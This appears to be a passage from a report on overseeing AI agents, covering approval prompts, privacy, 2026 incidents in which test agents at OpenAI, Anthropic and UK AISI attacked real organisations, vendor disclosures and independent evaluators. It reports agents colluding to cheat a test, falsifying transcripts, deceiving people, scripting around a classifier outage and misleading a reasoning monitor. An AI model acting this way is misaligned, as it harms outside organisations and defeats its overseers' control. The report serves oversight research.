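Approval steps leave records too, but these are hard to interpret. For example, we can't tell from the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users how many of them read the requests. Suppose an engineer receives 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The engineer would see a dangerous request about once every 100 working days. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time, and for months their log could look the same as a careful colleague's.

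An overall approval rate also can't show whether users pay less attention as a session goes on. That would require approval rates for early and late requests in the same session, and ideally the time users spent on each request. Better evidence comes from older software, such as permission prompts on phones and computers. Michael and Roesner note that earlier research found people often grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is consistent with that research but doesn't show whether fatigue was the cause.

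The number of approval requests people face depends a lot on product design. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, didn't let them set any permissions for the browser.

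Automatic review, now the default in Claude Code, reduces the number of approval requests people get, which should leave them more attention for each one. In Michael and Roesner's view, however, users can't easily see or control how the reviewing model decides. Engineers who used to approve too many requests may now not know which actions the software has approved for them.

Anthropic's internal records show automatic review stopping actions that the user hadn't authorised, including an attempt to publish a review under the user's name. They also show that people and models come to depend on automatic review. During an outage of the reviewing classifier, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote and saved a script that would let it keep running commands in future outages. A harness should therefore hold risky actions when the reviewer is unavailable, and the agent should not be able to change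 that rule.

### The privacy cost of inspecting customers' work

Monitoring an agent exposes more information than monitoring a chat. A chat log contains what the user chose to type, while an agent's record may include whole files, database entries, passwords and email that the agent read. Much of this information is about people who have never used the product. If the shop's agent reads customer orders while it checks the web server, the monitoring data will include those orders.

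False alarms make this worse. In the example of a million sessions, staff open about 1,000 harmless sessions to find nine harmful ones, so nearly everyone whose work they read has done nothing wrong. Automated reviewers can reduce how many sessions people see, but software still has to process every session. Removing names and passwords before review would help, though it can remove what a reviewer needs to judge whether the owner gave permission.

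Providers also need to keep records to look for patterns over time. Deleting the records after a few days would expose less data but could prevent investigators from reconstructing an attack that lasted several weeks.

Security teams have more to lose than most customers when a provider keeps records of their work. A record of an authorised test may list unpatched flaws in a client's systems and the steps that confirmed them, which an attacker would want to steal. The client may also have forbidden the tester to share such details with anyone. A tester who uses a monitored model may therefore need the client's consent for the provider to hold the record, as well as for the test itself.

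## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe a few serious failures in far more detail than monitoring records, which count many small ones. The reports often include dates and an account of who decided what. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had acted against other people's systems during security tests. Like the shop's supplier, the owners of those systems had not consented to contact with an agent.

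Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network. Testers usually turn off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, because blocking the model would prevent them from learning what it can do. Isolation is then the main protection for everyone outside the test.

### Twenty-two days from the first alert to the stop

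In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environment had a sandbox, outbound network limits and general security alerts, but the isolation failed. The environment didn't have the cyber classifiers, standing instructions or automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

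OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about test agents, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and removes some of the agents' access |
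| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The security tool worked on 27 June, and staff correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons for letting it continue. They may have expected a test of hacking ability to look like hacking, which is a problem for anyone who monitors this kind of work.

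OpenAI had another chance on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests restarted two days later. The leaders handling that incident didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved.

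The response on 19 July was also slow compared with how fast an agent works. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents got further into OpenAI's research infrastructure. After this incident, OpenAI adopted its rule about pausing work within 30 minutes.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

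They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test. The agents had therefore not been properly isolated from each other or from outside systems.

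Agents had also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which the recorded tool call or result was false. The examples were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither account establishes whether they do. This is a good reason for customers to keep network logs where an agent can't write to them.

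The investigation was limited to seven questions about which models were involved and what they did. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the break-in, or the company's response and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators say that the text notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. One such note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

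Because there was too much material to read in six days, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught several errors in its work and expect others remain. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Still, they read original transcripts that no other outsider had seen, and their account of the agents' behaviour is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's alone would be.

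### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

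A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without access to it. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. The models had their ordinary safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

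In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs with internet access. The missed runs included a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. By then the company had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

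### A test with internet access left on

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers gave the agents internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The testers had also turned off the providers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and that separation held.

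The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

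The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through general security monitoring, and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute told the public a week later. It had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions during the incident.

The agents also had no instructions on how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it look impossible to complete within scope. But the institute saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the conduct.

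The institute later replayed the scenario in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar results. Asking an agent whether it understands the scope therefore doesn't show a customer that it will stay in scope.

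OpenAI also had an incident involving an outside test environment. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website from a misconfigured test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and noted that the same environment had been involved in incidents at other labs. Two competing providers had therefore both depended on one testing company's network settings.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

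| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but isolation failed | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards on | Sandbox, network limits, general security alerts | Safety training | Virtual machines, general security monitoring |
| Safeguards off or missing | Classifiers, product instructions, automatic review, monitoring of reasoning | Classifiers, live monitoring | Classifiers, limits on internet use, live monitoring of agents |
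| Who noticed first | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion | Anthropic, months later in the earliest cases | The institute's security team |
| First public account | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July, and 9 September for the fourth | 4 August |

### Why customers' safeguards weren't there

A company that read about OpenAI's products in early July would have learned about classifiers, automatic review and other protections. Even if that description was accurate, Hugging Face couldn't have used it to judge its own risk, because the agents that broke in weren't running inside a product. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* now states that research settings differ from those customers use, and that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

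The same problem affects system cards, because models attempt their most dangerous tests with the fewest restrictions.

There is a good reason to turn off a classifier that would interfere with the test, but it doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor that acts only when an agent leaves the test needn't affect the agent's score. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't extended this to the evaluations in the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap: the company had spent months strengthening its internal security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts, after the tests had finished.

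The safeguards on ordinary products weren't running during these incidents, so the incidents don't show that those safeguards failed. But some customers work under conditions closer to the tests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards for its approved partners, and in August it was still writing rules for them. These incidents are therefore more relevant to a vetted testing firm than to a company using Fable.

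### Would the product's safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI states that its production safeguards "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It supports this with several findings that don't all establish the same thing.

OpenAI's tests indicate that its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk outputs in the security exercise. This is credible because the exercise's stated task is to produce an exploit. An ordinary customer therefore probably couldn't have started such a test. The result is weaker evidence about an agent that goes out of scope during a harmless task, or about an approved tester for whom OpenAI has relaxed the classifiers.

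OpenAI also repeated the exercise with the harness and standing instructions from its products. In "preliminary experiments", the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI doesn't give the earlier level or the number of runs. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the Codex harness in another.

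Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough at this scale. If it had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and a single agent had started the exchange of messages that drew in the others. The number could have been lower, because each agent would have had fewer others to learn from, but nobody has tested that publicly.

Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested. Because the agents shared what they learned, one missed action could have helped many of them. OpenAI recommends automatic review to customers but does not require it, so some may not have turned it on.

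OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had let the test continue after an alert two weeks before the break-in, so the new rule about pausing matters at least as much as the better monitor.

The evidence makes it likely that product safeguards would have prevented much of the activity, but it doesn't establish that they would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI ran all the tests itself, after it knew what had happened, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards.

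Anthropic's experience shows why such statements need testing. In July, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. In September, Anthropic published the results of checking this on the first three:

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
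| Automatic review, as in Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The offline monitor missed the most worrying case because Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim as true. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code, although that classifier also missed one of the incidents.

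### What changed afterwards

OpenAI first cut off or reduced the research environment's outside connections and shut down the models involved. By late August, it had barred high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, and required that work to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure wouldn't open a path to the internet. Some other research work could still fetch live web pages with case-by-case approval. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of this kind.

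In October, OpenAI went further and ended live internet access in frontier training, so models now train offline, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries and says they found weaknesses, including new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses than for an outside company to be harmed by them, but they suggest that the new isolation still needs work.

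Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a classifier for attempts to leave the test. When a model makes such an attempt, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now keep internet access off by default and verify this before every evaluation. They must also check that the task is possible, because agents often look for a way out when it isn't. OpenAI's incident supports this second check. The 898 tasks in its test included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

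Anthropic also changed how testers should describe limits in prompts. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real. A customer can write an agent's scope in the same way, at no cost.

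UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and it has been building live monitoring that can block actions outside the test. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

All these changes apply to training and testing, so the shop still has to set its own outbound network limits.

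### What a single case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Hugging Face's experience disproved the general claim, which a provider could have made before July, that a sandbox and network limits would contain its test agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that labs can no longer guarantee containment under current systems, which is a fair reading, though it doesn't mean that escapes are common.

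Case reports are also good evidence of how people responded. Regardless of how likely it is to happen again, the decision on 27 June revealed a weakness in OpenAI's procedures that a laboratory test of the model would have missed.

Incident reports are poor evidence about how often failures occur, even when they include numbers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at the UK institute, or about 21%. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, which is roughly 5,000 times lower.

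The two organisations counted different things. The institute gave every agent internet access and counted any unsanctioned action. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems, in runs with several models where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Neither rate applies to a customer's agent doing ordinary work with its safeguards on.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a case, and its first search missed an incident. The affected companies may not notice incidents themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. A provider may have no published incidents because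 its models are safer or because it has not searched.

### How the public accounts held up

OpenAI (2026) published its first account quickly, two days after the alert of 19 July. The account included the most important facts, which were that OpenAI's models were responsible and that they had been running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it didn't mention the June alert or the signs in May, so readers could easily have concluded that it had caught the problem at its first opportunity.

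A week later, OpenAI clarified that the "pre-release model" in its account was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. In the meantime, industry executives had demanded more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency".

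Hugging Face, whose systems were attacked, was the first to disclose the attack and the first to explain it at length. It then published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July. OpenAI published its full report almost a month later.

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. OpenAI first said that they broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many agents already had a way to produce the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully therefore wouldn't have removed the motive.

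In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models said they believed. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

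Anthropic's most encouraging example was its July report that its newest model stopped on its own when it realised the target was real. In later reruns, the same model usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck. Few companies publish evidence against their own good news, so the correction makes the rest of the September account more believable.

OpenAI still hasn't explained why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, or published enough about its safeguard experiments for outsiders to check them. Anthropic hasn't examined its fourth incident as closely as the first three, but it has arranged for METR to investigate all four over at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That is a much broader arrangement than the six days at OpenAI.

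## What surveys and outside reviews show

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their incidents and let outsiders examine some of the evidence. Most companies that sell agents disclose far less. The most detailed survey of these disclosures is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products, from its price to its emergency stop.

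The researchers used public information up to 31 December 2025, such as documentation, company websites and published papers. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but didn't test any product's safeguards. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

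### What the 30 products disclosed

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety, which gives 240 safety entries. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). A buyer can therefore find out what a product does much more easily than how anyone has tested its safety.

| What the researchers found | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
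| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about third-party testing | 23 |

An agent's system card covers the model together with its tools, which a card for the underlying model can't do. Staufer and colleagues count four products with such a card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper they count only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product, so the total presumably depends on how strictly one defines an agent's own card. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a web page about the survey, puts 13 products at "frontier levels of autonomy". Of those 13, only the four named above disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

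Four products that act on their own had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so staff might hesitate to act when a single agent misbehaved. Twelve products either didn't let customers monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a usage limit.

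Disclosure varied widely between companies. The researchers found information on all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but on only one field each for the agents from Moonshot and Manus. Products that automate business work had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. A company like the shop might well buy one of these business products and connect it to customer records.

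### What an empty entry proves

The Index uses "none found" when the researchers found no public information and "none" when they could confirm that something was absent. A vendor that describes its sandbox only to paying customers would therefore look the same as a vendor with no sandbox. The shop still can't rely on a safeguard it doesn't know about, but it should ask the vendor before assuming there isn't one.

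A filled-in entry can also contain little useful information. HubSpot names the firm that tried to break into its Breeze system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Naming the firm counts as information about testing, but it gives a customer almost nothing to evaluate.

Anyone can read the code of open-source software, which allows a partial check on how much the documents leave out. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. In 148 of them, the model could run commands that might change the machine it ran on. Of those 148, 137 (93%) had some form of approval or authorisation, 103 (70%) had a sandbox or other isolation, and 98 (66%) had permission rules.

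The Index found a documented sandbox in only 30% of its products. Some of the difference from the open projects probably comes from vendors that have a sandbox but don't describe it. However, the open projects included many coding tools, whose builders have an obvious reason to isolate commands, while the Index included many business platforms that mostly update records. We therefore can't use the two figures to estimate how many undocumented sandboxes exist.

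The open projects also had many gaps. In 45 of the 148, a model could run commands with no visible isolation. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control was present but did not test whether it worked. They found that 152 of the 157 projects gave an agent several routes to similar powers, the weakness Pirch and colleagues warned about. Tests that might reveal this weakness, such as attempts to cross a boundary or misuse several tools in sequence, were rare.

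OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more since the Index's cut-off. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 include detailed tests of what the models do with tools, some of them by outside firms. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of the evaluator's publications, includes pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covered agents used inside Google and Meta. But these companies are all large AI developers, which were already the most open group in the Index. We would need a new count to know whether vendors of business products have started to catch up.

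### Who supplies the sandbox

Lack of technology is no longer the main reason for these gaps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used documents from four vendors to rate 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models in use. It found that for 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production, though it may be incomplete or easy to defeat. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

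Ansari distinguishes the company that develops a model from the company that deploys it, and finds that most of this readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation. For example, a vendor's sandbox offers no protection if the customer never switches it on. To judge a product, a buyer has to know who must supply and configure each control. This varies considerably between the three products that Staufer and colleagues studied most closely.

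| Product, as of late 2025 | Where the agent acts | Who sets the limits | What the researchers couldn't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | OpenAI, with the user approving sensitive steps | Much less was missing than for the other two |
| Perplexity Comet | Web pages in the Comet browser | Perplexity, with few chances for the user to step in | A sandbox, safety tests of the agent, outside testing |
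| HubSpot Breeze | The customer's business records and tools | The customer, through permissions, roles and approval settings | The method and results of its security test |

OpenAI runs the computer on which ChatGPT Agent works, so it supplies the sandbox. Breeze's agent mostly works on internal databases, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere. Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act in the background without approval. Seven of the 13 business products in the Index had instructions for setting up guardrails but no documented sandbox or other containment.

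When responsibility is divided, a safeguard can be missing even if every published statement is accurate. Suppose the shop buys a server-checking agent from a builder that uses Claude. Anthropic's system card describes how well the model resists hidden instructions but does not cover the builder's network. The builder's security page lists its data-protection certificates and explains that customers can configure guardrails. The shop's engineer reads both documents and assumes that somebody has restricted the agent's outbound access, but nobody has, so the agent can reach the supplier's payment server.

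Staufer and colleagues think neither the platform nor the customer can easily discover this, because the platform can't foresee everything customers will do with the agent, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. The AI Agent Index website concludes that no single party bears clear responsibility. A contract may assign responsibility more clearly than the public documents do, but the supplier won't have seen the contract.

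The supplier may not be able to tell which product sent the stray request, and so may not know whom to ask about its safeguards. Only seven of the 30 products published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Requests from six looked to websites as if they came from an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

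### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic discloses more than most companies, so its August 2026 risk report is a good test of how much a long public document can establish. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, the document runs to 186 pages and raises Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological requests. Outsiders could not have learned of that gap from the company's documents while it lasted.

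Anthropic supports its misalignment rating with several claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed) and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and it expects its safeguards to prevent most of the catastrophic harm that remains possible. The rating could therefore be right even if one of these claims were weak.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Limited capabilities are reassuring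 only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result from such methods is weak evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that an assessment always clears a sound model. If the assessment also clears 20% of misaligned models, the chance that a cleared model is misaligned is

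(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

If the assessment clears 80% of misaligned models, a model it clears still has about an 8.2% chance of being misaligned, so the assessment has barely changed the initial estimate. METR didn't give figures like these, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, a company would have to test its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned, and those might be easier to catch than real cases.

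The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help an attacker. But the omission made the safeguards look better to readers of the public version, who would have had no way of knowing this without METR's review.

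Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. Allowing criticism this direct counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic has also responded to an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its assessment of a section in the February risk report. The original found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, and the updated version took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

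In November, METR published two more assessments, after much deeper access than before. They examine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although that topic is not closely related to security work, the assessments show what an evaluator can conclude with more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

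The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. METR had published its whole review in October, when it saw one document. In November it saw far more, but had to ask readers to trust its judgement.

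### What evaluators inside a company could check

Most outside testers use the same kind of connection to a model that customers do. They can find out how the model responds to an attack, but not whether an engineer reads the alert it triggers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators already place inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

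Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to examine at least three areas. They would check whether monitoring covers the agents' important actions and reliably flags harmful ones, and whether anyone follows up. They would review the security controls to see what limits the company places on its agents and whether an agent can get around them. They would also test models' alignment throughout development, whereas a public system card usually describes a model that is about to be released.

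An evaluator inside OpenAI could check the company's 30-minute rule, for example, by picking 50 past alerts, seeing when each one reached a person, and asking that person what happened next. A similar check before July might have revealed how staff handled alerts from security tests. The evaluator could also compare the lists of running and monitored agents, which would quickly show whether the company had left its security tests out of monitoring.

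In two short trials, outsiders found weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring that the experienced staff working on it had missed. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. Both trials covered only internal systems, and they don't show how many weaknesses remain.

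A company can also prepare for a short visit, and a monitor that works in March may have a gap by June. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators should get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. A named senior employee should be responsible for the response, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

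Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

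These arrangements would help customers judge a provider's monitoring, but they wouldn't close the gap in the web-server example, because Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how AI developers use their own models internally. An evaluator at Anthropic might not learn that a small software builder had left its customers' agents with unrestricted network access.

### Independence and secrecy

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with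 such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR has some protection against financial pressure because it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR's published work is also evidence against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic, since its reviews in May, October and November each included conclusions the company can't have welcomed. Still, readers can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

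The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor after a bad report, but Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't evaluate Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's permission. Using several evaluators would reduce the influence of any one friendship, but Anthropic would still control their access.

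Outside reviews can also put confidential information at risk. Evaluators inside a company may see its training methods, the weaknesses of its monitors or customers' data, and an evaluator who works with several competitors is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

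Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some of these precautions could weaken the assessment. For example, an employee may not tell an evaluator about an ignored alert with a supervisor in the room. Companies may also call a finding confidential because they worry it will cause legal trouble. The proposed remedy is to give companies a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. METR's November reports included such statements, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing.

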